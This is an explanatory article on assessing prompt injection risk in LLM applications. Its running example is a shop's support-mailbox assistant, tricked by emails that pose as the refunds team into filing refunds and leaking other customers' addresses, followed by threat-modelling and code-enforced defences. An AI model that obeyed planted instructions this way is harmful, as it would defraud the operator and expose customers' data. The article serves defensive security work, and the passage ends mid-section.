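# Prompt injection in application security assessments: threat models, code reviews and penetration tests that treat language inputs as code

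## How text reaches a language model, and how software is assessed for security

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a language model. The attacker supplies text that makes the model act against the intentions of the application's developer or user. A language model (LLM) is a program that continues a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Companies build these models into mail clients, search tools and customer service systems, where the output can trigger real operations, so text in an email or a web page can change what the software does. Security teams have to assess such software, and their existing methods are threat modelling, code review and penetration testing.

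OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software weaknesses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP released the third version of its list for LLM applications on 4 August 2026, and prompt injection ranked first for the third year running, although the number of recorded incidents was still fairly low.

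### How an application assembles a prompt

An application sends the model a request containing text, and the model returns a continuation based only on that text and its training. Prompt assembly is the code that joins the pieces of the request. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) gives a very simple example, a translation service. Its developer writes a fixed sentence asking for a translation into Spanish, and the program appends the customer's text.

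Applications now combine much more text into the model's input. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, usually comes first. In an example from NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, it tells the model to be a helpful and concise financial assistant. The user's text follows, along with earlier turns of the conversation, because the application sends the history again with every request. Many applications also search a database or the web for relevant passages and add those, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Applications can also load memory, which is text saved from an earlier session, such as a file of notes. The input also includes descriptions of the available tools, which OpenAI inserts into the system message, according to its developer guide *Function calling*.

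The developer and the user each write part of a language model's input, and the rest may come from people neither of them has heard of. Authorship is even harder to trace in long sessions. When a conversation nears the limit of what the model can take in, some applications have the model summarise it and start afresh from the summary, a step that Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls compaction. The summary can include a paraphrased sentence from a web page with no record of where it came from.

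Developers can mark the pieces of the input, for instance by putting tags around a retrieved document. The marks help, but they are more text in the same sequence. NIST traces many of the weaknesses in LLM applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C likewise explains that inside the model there is no "data" or "instructions", only the next token to predict.

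### From output to action

What comes back is text too, and the application decides what becomes of it. It may display the text as an answer, place it in a web page, or build a command from it. A tool call is an output that the application carries out as an action, such as a database query or an email. The guide from OpenAI breaks the exchange into five steps:

1. The application sends a request that includes a list of tools.
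2. The model returns a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments.
3. The application runs its own code with those arguments.
4. The application sends the result to the model in a second request.
5. The model returns a final answer, or further tool calls.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states explicitly that the model runs nothing itself. The model emits a structured request, and ordinary code carries it out. This matters for security because the code in step 3 can refuse the request. For some tools, however, such as web search, the model's provider runs the code on its own servers, and several searches may have finished before the application receives anything.

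According to the OpenAI guide, the model's output determines by default whether to call a tool and how many times. A "strict" setting makes each call match the format the developer declared, so that, for example, an amount is a number and no field is missing. The setting doesn't check whether the call is appropriate, so a correctly formatted refund can still go to the wrong person.

An agent is an application that repeats these steps until the model outputs no more tool calls, letting the model choose a series of calls to reach a goal. Anthropic defines agents more briefly as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Each pass through the loop adds a tool result to the input, and that result may contain text from a new outside source.

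### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is direct when the attacker types to the model, and indirect when the attacker plants text in content that the model later reads for someone else.

Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022, in response to examples that Riley Goodside had posted the day before. Goodside had instructed GPT-3 to translate a text into French, but the text contained a competing instruction, which the model followed. It still did so after Goodside added a warning to the original instruction that the text might contain tricks.

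In February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on real products. One was the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read the page the user had open. Text on the page that human visitors could not see was enough to change the sidebar's behaviour. An attacker can also wait for a search engine to pick up a poisoned page, send an email to someone whose assistant will process it, or trick people into pasting the text themselves. Greshake and colleagues also described a mail assistant that reads an email containing instructions, accesses personal data and sends it out. They noted that an assistant able to both read and send mail could pass the planted text on to further victims, as a computer worm does.

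David C gives a more everyday example. A recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a sentence in their CV that tells the model to approve it. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system.

NIST distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection by what the attacker controls. A direct attacker can send queries to the model, while an indirect attacker can modify a resource the model will take in, such as a document or web page. A jailbreak is a narrower kind of attack, usually by the user, that tries to get past the restrictions on what a model may produce. Security researchers disagree about whether injected text is strictly code, but anyone who can write into the input has some chance of steering the output.

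### Threat modelling

The three assessment activities are easiest to understand in software that doesn't contain a model, such as a refund form on a shop's website. A customer logs in, picks an order and enters a reason, and a member of staff approves or rejects the request.

A threat model is a structured account of what a system protects, who might attack it, by which routes, and what the team does about it. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* sets out a typical procedure. The team first writes down what the system is for and what it holds of value, here money and customer records. It then draws a data-flow diagram of the people, outside systems, processes and data stores, with arrows for the data that moves between them. Next it marks the trust boundaries, the points where data passes between parts of the system with different levels of trust. On the refund form,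 the obvious one is between the customer's browser and the shop's server, and anything that crosses it needs checking.

Next the team asks what could go wrong with each element of the diagram. STRIDE, a common aid for this step, is named for the initials of six kinds of threat.

| Category | Meaning | On the refund form |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A false claim of identity | Someone logs in as another customer |
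| Tampering | Unauthorised change to data | A customer alters the amount after the page has calculated it |
| Repudiation | Doing something and then denying it | A customer denies having filed a request, and no log settles the matter |
| Information disclosure | Leaking sensitive data | A changed order number in the web address brings up a stranger's order |
| Denial of service | Crashing or overloading the system | A script files a million requests |
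| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | A customer reaches the staff page and approves the request |

Microsoft recommends at least two hours for a threat modeling session and expects the team to spend the first hour reaching a shared understanding of the system. It also warns that STRIDE can miss important design flaws that people find only by thinking like an attacker. The session produces a diagram, a list of threats with a severity for each, and work items for the fixes, some of which later become security tests. The best time to hold it is the design stage, when changes are easy to make.

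Adam Shostack, who writes on threat modelling, says that these diagrams can represent LLMs without being extended, and that STRIDE still applies to the whole system around the model. The model is then another process on the diagram, but its behaviour depends on the wording of its inputs.

### Secure-development review

NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) is a catalogue of good practice, and *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025) is a draft revision that was open for public comment until 30 January 2026. NIST's *PW.7* covers finding vulnerabilities before release through code review, where a person reads the code, code analysis, where tools search it for problems, or both. The Art of Service's *SP800-218-PW.7.2*, an entry in a compliance catalogue, describes the companion task of checking the code against the organisation's secure coding standards, then recording the issues and sorting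 them by urgency. On the refund form, a reviewer might notice that the server never checks whether the order belongs to the logged-in customer.

The practice covers source code, scripts and any other code that an organisation "deems human-readable". A team could therefore decide that its system prompt counts, and review each change to it. The review would still miss any document that someone writes afterwards and the application then retrieves.

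### Penetration testing

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Ministry of Testing's glossary entry *Penetration testing (Pen testing)* quotes the NCSC's definition, in which testers use "the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". The entry also compares a test to a financial audit, in which an auditor checks whether the finance team's year-round bookkeeping process is sound. On this view, a penetration test should not be an organisation's main way of finding vulnerabilities.

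The usual outline of a penetration test goes back to NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008). DTI Techs' *The penetration testing process* gives the four phases as planning, discovery, attack and reporting. The testers agree the scope with the owner, map the target, try to exploit what they have found, and deliver a report, which the owner then has to act on.

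The UK Health Security Agency's *Penetration testing* sets fairly typical rules for when its software teams must test. They need a test by qualified, independent testers before the first release to production, at least once a year after that, and again after any significant architectural change. The last trigger fits the refund form well, but it fits an LLM application less well because a new model version or a reworded paragraph in the system prompt can change what the application does without changing its architecture.

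### A support mailbox as the running example

Suppose the shop replaces its refund form with an assistant that reads the support mailbox, looks up customer records, sends replies and files refund requests. These functions are ordinary. The sample tools in the OpenAI guide include one that looks up account details and one that refunds a lost order. The assistant's input contains the following.

| Input | Contents | Who writes it |
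|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool descriptions | The job, the refund rules, the four tools | The developer |
| Incoming email | Subject, body, attachments, earlier messages in the thread | Anyone who knows the address |
| Help articles | Passages that a search finds for each email | Shop staff |
| Customer record | Name, address, orders, staff notes, delivery instructions | Staff, and customers through their account page |
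| Memory | Short notes on earlier cases | The model, from earlier emails |

The assistant's four tools read the mailbox, look up a record by name or order number, send an email from the support address, and file a refund request. They all run under one service account, which can open every customer's record and send email to any address. The payment system automatically pays refund requests under $50 to the card used for the order, and a clerk approves larger ones. Staff do not watch the assistant as it works, but they can read its sent mail afterwards.

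Suppose a stranger buys one cheap item and then emails the shop to ask about delivery. A later paragraph of the email imitates a note from the shop's refunds team, saying that a refund for this order is approved and the assistant should file it. The application puts the whole email into the model's input, after the system prompt. If the model follows that paragraph, it outputs a refund call with a valid order number and an amount under $50. The application's code finds every field valid and files the request, and the payment system pays the refund.

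The stranger got the money without guessing a password or sending malformed data. The old form let customers state a reason but gave them no way to speak as the staff. The assistant reads the customer's email and the shop's rules as one text, and acts with the shop's authority. Security engineers have long called such a component a confused deputy, meaning a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its privileges. A customer who falsely reports a lost parcel may also get the money, but that is ordinary lying, and a human clerk could fall for the same story. An email becomes an injection when it supplies the decision as well as the facts, though the distinction will not always be clear in a real mailbox.

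Leaking data takes two tool calls. The stranger sends an email, again disguised as an internal note, requesting the address on another customer's order. The model outputs a call to look up that order, and the application adds the record to the input. The model then outputs a second call, which sends the stranger a reply containing the address. The assistant makes both kinds of call routinely, and only the combination is wrong. David C suggests judging the worst case by imagining that the attacker has direct access to the tools. With this mailbox assistant, the attacker could read every customer record and email anyone in the shop's name.

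An attacker with a customer account can also plant text without sending an email, by typing it into the delivery instructions on the account page, where it stays until the assistant next opens that record. The delay can be longer if the text enters the model's memory. Greshake and colleagues noted that an injection that gets the model to copy it into memory can persist across sessions, so in the mailbox example it could resurface while the assistant is answering somebody else.

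## Is language code? The theoretical case and its limits

When a program might run its input as a command, security teams assume the input is hostile, trace it through the program, and fix the place where it can do harm. If an email to a shop's support mailbox counts as code, they should handle it the same way when an AI assistant reads it. Several recent authors argue that it does count as code, but the UK's NCSC considers the comparison with code injection dangerous because it leads designers to expect a fix that doesn't exist.

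### The case for calling it code

Microsoft's 2026 guidance on threat modelling, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, begins by contrasting traditional software, which treats untrusted input as data, with AI systems, where hostile text "can be interpreted as executable intent". Microsoft says the same of images and audio. It tells teams to treat prompt assembly as a separate security boundary, because assumptions about which text to trust build up there unnoticed.

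Leath and Huang (2026) call prompt injection a new class of code execution vulnerability in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, an article for the industry association Cloud Security Alliance. The "code" is natural language, and the "interpreter" is a model with system privileges. In their example, a model reads a chat message and its output goes straight to a component that can run shell commands, edit files and query a database, with no permission check in between. A conventional scanner flags the shell command but misses that its arguments come from a model that has read untrusted text. The article also promotes Leath's own scanner. The example is a "representative" agent with no product name, so it explains the flaw but doesn't show how common it is.

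Some applications literally turn language into code. Martin R, in *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, a 2023 post for the NCSC, describes MathGPT, which converted questions in ordinary language into code and ran it. A security researcher used this to get into the system hosting MathGPT and extract a secret key. The support assistant doesn't run code written by the model, but an outsider's text can still steer its tools, which is close enough to running code where the shop's money is concerned.

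### How parameterised queries cure SQL injection

Programs query databases in SQL, and SQL injection is the best-known way for an outsider's data to run as a command. It could have affected the shop's old refund form as follows.

1. A customer types an order number into the form.
2. The program joins the typed text to its own query, making one string.
3. The database parses the string, using SQL's grammar to tell commands from values. A quotation mark ends a value.
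4. If the customer typed a quotation mark and then a further condition, the parser reads the condition as part of the query.
5. The database runs the altered query with the program's rights, and may return every customer's orders.

With a parameterised query, the program first sends the query with a placeholder for the order number. Once the database has parsed it, the structure of the command can't change. The program sends the customer's text separately, and the database only compares it with the stored order numbers, so text that looks like SQL is treated as an order number that doesn't exist.

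This repair is satisfying for an assessor because a reviewer can search the source for every place where the program builds a query by joining strings, replace each one, and close the ticket, all without a list of dangerous inputs. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, summarise this history as "detection lost and structure won". They also cite cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's input runs as a script in another visitor's browser. Developers contained it by encoding output and restricting where scripts may come from.

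Set beside the old form, the support assistant goes through nearly the same steps.

| Step | SQL injection on the old form | Prompt injection on the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The order number field | The body of an email |
| Joining | The program adds the text to a query | The program adds the text to the model's input |
| Interpretation | A parser applies SQL's grammar | The model predicts the next token from the whole input |
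| Effect | The database acts with the program's rights | The application acts with the service account's rights |
| Repair | A placeholder | No known equivalent |

### Why the cure doesn't carry over

A placeholder in a database query works because the database has a parser that separates commands from values. David C argued in December 2025 that a language model only predicts the next token, so the application has no point at which it could fix the instructions before untrusted text such as an email arrives. Narisetty and colleagues add that natural language has no grammar that marks a sentence as a command, and that developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

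Message roles are only a partial counterexample, because the model learns to rank them and no parser enforces the ranking. Providers let an application label text as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and train their models to give the labels different weight. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) summarises several vendors' documents as a ranking of authority, with the provider's and developer's prompts near the top and the end user's message in the middle. Tool results, retrieved documents and web pages have no authority. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, point out that attackers can include delimiters too, and can claim priority for their own text. An assessor should still check the labels, because a developer who passes an email to the model as a user message may be giving a stranger's text the same authority as the user's.

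Some researchers have tried to prove that no safeguard of this kind can be perfect. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider models that use one shared table to turn every token into a vector. The word "approved" gets the same vector in the system prompt and in a stranger's email, so its source can't be identified from the vector. More generally, if trusted and untrusted text produce overlapping distributions of internal states, even the best guess at the source is sometimes wrong. When both sources are equally likely, that guess has an error rate of ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

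The model computes its tool calls from states that mix in the untrusted text, and developers can train it on only finitely many of the endless ways to encode a request. Pant and colleagues conclude that nothing inside such a model can guarantee that its tool calls depend on a text's meaning and not on its encoding. This requirement is minimal, since even a model that followed every planted order, however encoded, would meet it. A system that can't guarantee this much can't guarantee resistance to injection. The proof is weaker for states deeper inside the model, where the overlap is an assumption. It also doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed, and it doesn't apply if instructions and outside text go through separate encoders or if a program outside the model decides which tool calls to allow.

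*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) covers wrappers that rewrite each prompt before the model receives it and leave safe prompts unchanged. The proof assumes that prompts form a connected space and that small changes to a prompt cause only small changes to its rewritten version. Because the wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged right up to the border with unsafe ones, it must also leave at least one prompt on the border unchanged. The result has limited reach because real text consists of discrete tokens, a prompt on the border is only just unsafe, and the theorem doesn't cover filters that refuse prompts outright.

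Neither proof is really needed to make the practical point that nobody has found an equivalent of SQL's query placeholders for language models. Damianakis and Psounis report broad agreement among researchers that prompt injection is "not solvable, only containable".

The NCSC had been cautious about the comparison with SQL injection from the start. In August 2023, David C's *Exercise caution when building off LLMs* described SQL injection as a well-known problem that had become much rarer, and suggested that testing LLM applications might take methods closer to social engineering. A blog post by the security company ThreatDown, *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*, called prompt injection "not very different from other injection attacks", which the NCSC had not written.

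In the December 2025 article, David C warns designers that people who know web security tend to assume prompt injection is conceptually similar to SQL injection, and to build as if the model kept instructions and data apart. SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on SQL and few had defences, and better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add generative AI to most applications. Buffer overflows may be a better guide to what follows. In these attacks, overlong input spills into memory that the processor treats as instructions. Pant and colleagues note that engineers needed roughly three decades of layered measures to contain them, because no single measure was enough.

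### A deputy that stays confusable

David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead. In ordinary software, a developer can repair a confused deputy, for example by making the program check each request against the rights of the person who sent it. On the old refund form, checking that the order belongs to the logged-in customer would be enough. A language model can't make this check reliably because it can't reliably tell whose request it is acting on. The weakness therefore remains, and the designer's job is to limit what the deputy can do.

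Confusion also doesn't require anything that looks like code. Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) discusses an attack in which a stranger used Meta's support assistant to reroute a celebrity's recovery email. The assistant had permission for every operation it performed. A human support worker would probably have become suspicious and refused, but nobody had written that refusal into the software. The shop is in a similar position, since a clerk would have noticed that a note from "the refunds team" came from an outside address.

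### The same sentence as attack and as request

The text of an email may not be enough to tell whether it contains an attack. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, imagine a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." The sentence is content to summarize if the user has asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user has asked the assistant to carry out the document's instructions.

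If the same text is an attack in one situation and harmless in another, a filter that reads only the text will label it the same way both times and be wrong once. More training doesn't help, because the missing information isn't in the text.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines security as a relation between an action and its context. In its example, the same instruction to delete a file is routine cleanup in one setting and sabotage in another. The framework checks whether the instruction came from an authenticated source, whether the user authorised the objective, whether the action serves it, and whether the flow of information respects everyone's permissions. Software can't look all of this up, and in particular has to infer which part of the input led to a given tool call.

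The problem is especially bad in a support mailbox, because the assistant is meant to act on customers' requests, such as "Please refund my order."

*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) reports that most detectors still judge the untrusted text alone. The paper's own detector also uses the user's request and the surrounding sentences. It measures how much a numerical representation of the request and the document together changes when one sentence is left out. This adds some of the missing context, but not who wrote the sentence.

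Deleting suspicious text can also remove content that the task needs. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a product review that contains an instruction. A translator should translate the instruction faithfully, but a summariser must not let it steer the summary. The paper uses 1,168 test cases in which the output shows whether a model followed a planted question, processed it as data or ignored it. Of 48 combinations of models, settings and defences, none did well at both resisting the planted text and preserving it. The most secure combinations avoided following it in 99.3% of cases, but dropped it in more than a quarter. The model that dropped it least, in 3.5% of cases, resisted it in only 47.8%. The models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better. In the support mailbox, the dropped sentence could be the customer's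 request.

The argument from context shows that a filter reading only the text must make some mistakes, but those mistakes could be rare. A stranger's email that imitates an internal note, for example, is suspicious in almost any context.

### Privileges as an intersection

If nobody can reliably decide which text to follow, designers can still reduce what follows from a wrong decision. David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to those of that party. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, extended the rule to several parties. An agent that has read emails from X and Y may take only the actions that its owner would allow both X and Y to take. In terms of sets,

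E = P(A) ∩ P(x₁) ∩ … ∩ P(xₙ)

Here P(A) is the set of actions open to the assistant's account, x₁ to xₙ are the parties whose text is in the input, P(x) is what each of them may do, and E is what the assistant may still do. Adding a party can only shrink E or leave it unchanged. Narisetty and colleagues connect this idea with Biba's integrity model. In one version of that model, a program that reads less trustworthy data drops to the level of that data and can no longer write to anything above that level.

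To apply the rule, the shop must write down what each party may do. Staff may do everything the service account can. A logged-in customer may open their own record and request a refund for their own orders. Anyone may read the help articles. The shop can also decide that anyone who writes in may get a reply.

| Text in the input | What the assistant may still do |
|---|---|
| System prompt and help articles | Everything the service account allows |
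| These, and an email from an unknown sender | Search the help articles, reply to that sender |
| These, and a message from one logged-in customer | Search the help articles, reply to that customer, open their record, request a refund for their orders |
| These, and messages from two logged-in customers | Search the help articles |
| These, and memory notes based on many people's emails | Search the help articles |

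Both mailbox attacks now fail. Once the assistant has read a stranger's email, it can't look up another customer's address or file a refund, even if the email convincingly imitates the refunds team. But if the application loaded a customer's record before the email came in, that record is still in the input, and the assistant could copy it into the reply. The application therefore has to start processing each email with an input that contains only what the sender is allowed to see.

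The shop loses a lot of functionality in return. An ordinary email doesn't prove who sent it, so a customer who writes in about a late parcel gets general advice and a link to log in. The assistant can't work through the inbox in one session, because after reading emails from two people it can't reply to either. It also can't use its notes on earlier cases. Small refunds are no longer immediate, because a clerk has to approve them all again. Customers may only request refunds, but requests under $50 were paid automatically, so filing one did more than a customer is allowed to do.

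The shop has to make an exception even for replies, because no stranger has the right to send mail from its address. Senders can forge a return address, so a stranger could use that exception to make the shop write to somebody else.

The Hacker News commenter suggested a way to recover some of these functions. A separate model reads the message and fills in a short form, for example with an order number and one of five request types. Ordinary code checks the form against the sender's rights, and the main agent acts on the form without reading the message. The form has no free-text field, since free text could carry instructions. Another participant objected that nobody can sanitise data going into a model. The commenter agreed that some risk remains but considered it minor if the permitted values are narrow enough. For logged-in customers, the shop could then handle many refund requests in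 one session, but the main agent would never learn the customer's reasons.

Some developers will find this tradeoff unacceptable. In the same discussion, a developer of GitHub's connector for AI agents described working on private code while an agent searches a public library's bug reports. This risks injection, but the agent can't easily do the job otherwise. The developer thought it reasonable for some users to accept the risk if they inspect each tool call themselves.

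The rule also depends on correct labels. Chang and colleagues point out that an attacker inside the organisation can write from a trusted address, and that an agent can retrieve a planted rule from its memory as if it were trusted guidance. Users can also paste in text that somebody else wrote. Systems such as CaMeL and FIDES enforce related restrictions in ordinary code, but agents complete fewer tasks under them.

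### Writing up the finding

The analogy with code helps an assessor find flaws but not repair them. Microsoft advises teams to treat every boundary where outside data can influence prompts, memory or actions as high-risk by default. For the support assistant, that includes the delivery instructions and the memory notes, although the shop stores both in its own systems. The assessor can also trace data as in a code review, starting from text that an outsider can write and following it through prompt assembly and the model to each tool, which taint analysis would call a sink. Because the model is part of that path, the assessor should pessimistically assume that any text in the input might produce any tool call the application accepts.

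The analogy misleads when an assessment report recommends "sanitise the input" and the team closes the ticket once a filter blocks the tester's email. Retesting with that email shows only that the filter catches it. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases because attackers can reword an attack in endless ways.

A more useful finding includes the route and the possible loss: anyone who knows the support address may be able to trigger refunds under $50 and obtain other customers' addresses. The team could remove the refund and lookup tools from any session that reads email, and a reviewer could verify that change in ordinary code. If the shop keeps the tools to serve its customers, a named person has to accept the remaining risk. Microsoft regards such risk as an expected property of systems whose behaviour varies from run to run, and says the aim should be to limit the damage. David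 C adds that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

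## Threat models that include language inputs

Before anyone at the shop accepts the remaining risk, someone has to write it down, usually in a threat model. The procedure for ordinary software still works for the support assistant, but each step takes longer than it did for the refund form because any text that reaches the model might influence how it uses its tools.

### What the shop protects

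In its February 2026 guidance, Microsoft advises teams to list their assets before they think about attacks. The refund form had two, money and customer records. Microsoft's list for AI systems adds the integrity of instructions and contextual data, the integrity of the agent's actions, and users' trust, which it says teams often under-protect because it is abstract. For the support assistant, the list might be:

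- the money that the payment system pays out without a clerk
- customer records, including staff notes
- the other messages in the mailbox
- the shop's ability to write to people under its own name
- the integrity of instructions, meaning that the refund rules, help articles and memory notes contain only what the shop intended
- the integrity of actions, meaning that each refund and each email answers a genuine request from someone entitled to make it

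Injection damages the last two before the others, although they sound vague. When the stranger's email imitated the refunds team, the assistant filed a refund that no one at the shop had decided to grant.

Threat models can easily overlook the other messages in the mailbox. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of an email that asks an assistant to forward its owner's password-reset messages. If the shop's staff have registered the support address with a courier's website, a stranger can request a password reset there, and the link will arrive in the mailbox the assistant reads.

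### Where outside text gets in

The team next lists every channel that brings text to the model. The assistant has five kinds of input, but the team divides some of them further because different people can write to different parts.

| Channel | Who can write to it | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Email subject, body and sender's display name | Anyone | The display name can be "Refunds team" |
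| Quoted earlier messages | Anyone | A sender can edit the quotations, including replies from staff |
| Attachments and images | Anyone | The model may receive hidden text that the mail program doesn't display |
| Name, address and delivery instructions | Any customer with an account | The text comes from the shop's own database |
| Staff notes | Staff | Staff paste in customers' words |
| Help articles | Staff | Staff copy passages from suppliers, and one article reaches many customers |
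| Memory notes | The model | The model paraphrases strangers' emails |

The code that joins these pieces can create another vulnerability, which nccdavid (2024) calls parameter smuggling in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, a paper for the security consultancy NCC Group. Suppose the application lists a customer's details one per line. A customer types a line break into the delivery instructions, followed by a line that looks like another field, such as a refund status. The model then reads a field that the database doesn't contain. nccdavid warns that this may work even when the application has properly cleaned the delivery instructions, because a model interprets its input loosely.

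### Two boundaries on the diagram

The refund form's diagram could safely show the customer database inside the trust boundary. If the team draws the assistant's diagram the same way, the delivery instructions appear to come from a trusted place and nobody checks them. The team should draw a boundary around prompt assembly and label each arrow that crosses it with who can write the text, regardless of which system stores it.

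The threat model also needs a boundary between the model's output and the code that runs the tool calls. nccdavid argues that language models "should themselves be considered potential threat actors", and that the model should have no access to anything an attacker wouldn't be allowed to reach. NCC Group calls this method Models-As-Threat-Actors, or MATA. On the shop's diagram, the model moves outside, next to the customer's browser, and every internal service it can call needs the same login and permission checks as a service on the public internet. Security engineers can then ask what an anonymous caller could do with each service, which they do every day, instead of whether someone could fool the model, which is hard to answer.

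### The worst use of each tool

The answer for the shop's four tools is bad.

| Tool | What the model chooses | Worst use |
|---|---|---|
| Read the mailbox | Which messages to open | Collecting other customers' emails and password-reset links |
| Look up a record | Any name or order number | Copying the customer list, one call at a time |
| Send an email | Recipient and text | Passing data to a stranger, or committing fraud in the shop's name |
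| File a refund | Order and amount | Refunding every order under $50 |

Refunds go to the card used for the order, so a thief can profit only from their own purchases, but a saboteur could make the shop refund thousands of purchases made by other people. The harm comes mostly from the middle column. An email tool that always writes to one fixed address is much less dangerous than one that lets the model choose the recipient.

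### "Never do" rules and the code that enforces them

Microsoft wants teams to set "never do" boundaries, actions that the system must not take whatever the benefit. "Never obey instructions in an email" sounds like a good one, but no program can test it. A useful rule mentions only things that ordinary code can check:

1. Never open a record other than the one that matches the sender's address.
2. Never write about an order to any address except the one on that record.
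3. Never pay a refund without a clerk unless the courier's tracking data lists the parcel as lost.
4. Never store free text in memory.
5. Never send a link to a website other than the shop's.

The shop can now replace most of the model's choices with deterministic controls. Before the model runs, the application matches the sender's address to a record and loads the fields that the customer can see on their own account page. It also supplies a single email thread in a fresh session, so the assistant no longer needs the lookup and mailbox tools. The email tool no longer has a recipient field. If the sender matches no record, the assistant can only search the help articles and reply to that sender. The refund tool accepts only an order number. Code checks that the order is on the loaded record, reads the amount from the order and checks the courier's data. All other refund requests go to a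 clerk, who sees the customer's original email beside the assistant's summary.

This is looser than the rule that limits the assistant's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text, because someone can open a record with an unverified sender address. The shop can probably tolerate that, since a forger gains very little when the reply and the refund both go to the real customer.

The courier's data is useful because the person asking for money can't write to it. nccdavid describes a similar arrangement in a factory where a model decides when conditions are dangerous enough to stop production. The factory can keep the model as long as ordinary code also checks for conditions known to be dangerous and stops the line if the model fails to.

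Some common safeguards don't belong in this part of the threat model. Microsoft recommends separating instructions from untrusted content, marking outside text, giving tools only the privileges they need, using allow lists, requiring human approval for risky actions, and checking output. Code can enforce all of these except the separation and the marking, which depend on the model. nccdavid lists canary values (secret strings whose absence from a reply shows that something has changed the model's behaviour) and watchdog models among the "soft" controls, and considers them insufficient as a main defence. The shop should still mark outside text, since this takes little effort, but it shouldn't rely on the marks when it estimates what could still go wrong.

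Another option is to keep the untrusted text away from the model that uses the tools. In nccdavid's version, that model puts a placeholder in its answer, a second model without tools summarises the untrusted text, and the application then replaces the placeholder with the summary. The first model never receives the summary. This would suit product reviews or a long attachment, but not the email itself, because the assistant has to act on the customer's request.

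### The finished table

The table below gives each threat its STRIDE category and its worst-case impact before any controls.

| Threat | STRIDE category | Impact | Control in code | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email imitates the refunds team and obtains a refund | Elevation of privilege | High | Order must be the sender's; courier must list the parcel as lost | A clerk may believe a false story |
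| Email asks for another customer's address | Information disclosure | High | Session holds only the sender's record; reply goes to the address on it | Someone who has taken over a customer's email account |
| Email asks for other messages, such as reset links | Information disclosure | High | Application supplies one thread | Whatever that thread quotes |
| Customer plants text or a false field in delivery instructions | Tampering | Medium | Text reaches only its author's sessions | Author misleads the assistant about their own order |
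| Planted memory note affects later customers | Tampering | High | Memory holds only an order number, a date and a category | Wrong category |
| Poisoned help article reaches every customer | Tampering | High | Publishing needs a second person's approval; code removes invisible characters | Bad advice until someone notices |
| Attacker gets the assistant to make false promises in the shop's name | Spoofing | Medium | Links only to the shop's site | Any other wording |
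| Nobody can tell why the assistant filed a refund | Repudiation | Medium | Log the full input and every call | Log shows what the model read, not which part caused the call |
| Logs expose customers' emails | Information disclosure | Medium | Few staff have access; automatic deletion | Those staff |
| Floods of long emails run up the model bill | Denial of service | Low | Limits per sender and per day | Attackers with many addresses |

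The delivery instructions show that the shop needs to know little about the text itself. It does not scan them for signs of an attack, but they now reach only the sessions of the customer who wrote them.

Each entry in the last column needs an owner and a response. The head of customer service might accept that the assistant will sometimes send a foolish reply if staff read a sample of its sent mail every week. For refunds, code could stop automatic payments when the daily total passes a limit and send the rest to the clerk. Microsoft insists that even unlikely threats need a response plan, and that a team should rethink a feature it can't defend without unacceptable harm. Microsoft's shorter guide, *Complete AI threat modeling*, lists the drawbacks of such controls as added complexity, slower responses and staff time for review. It measures success by whether a team discovers misuse through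 its own logs and not mainly through users' reports.

The table also goes out of date quickly. Leath and Huang describe one developer adding a tool, another rewording the system prompt, and someone else connecting a new memory store. Their scanner, which drafts threat models from source code, compares each proposed code change with the previous version and reports only new threats. It can't detect a change to a help article, so the shop would need a separate rule for new sources of text.

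### Impact and likelihood

Security teams usually rank threats by multiplying likelihood by impact. In *STRIDE-AI*, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) rate each from 1 to 5. A score of 20 or more is critical, 12 to 19 is high, 6 to 11 is medium, and 5 or less is low.

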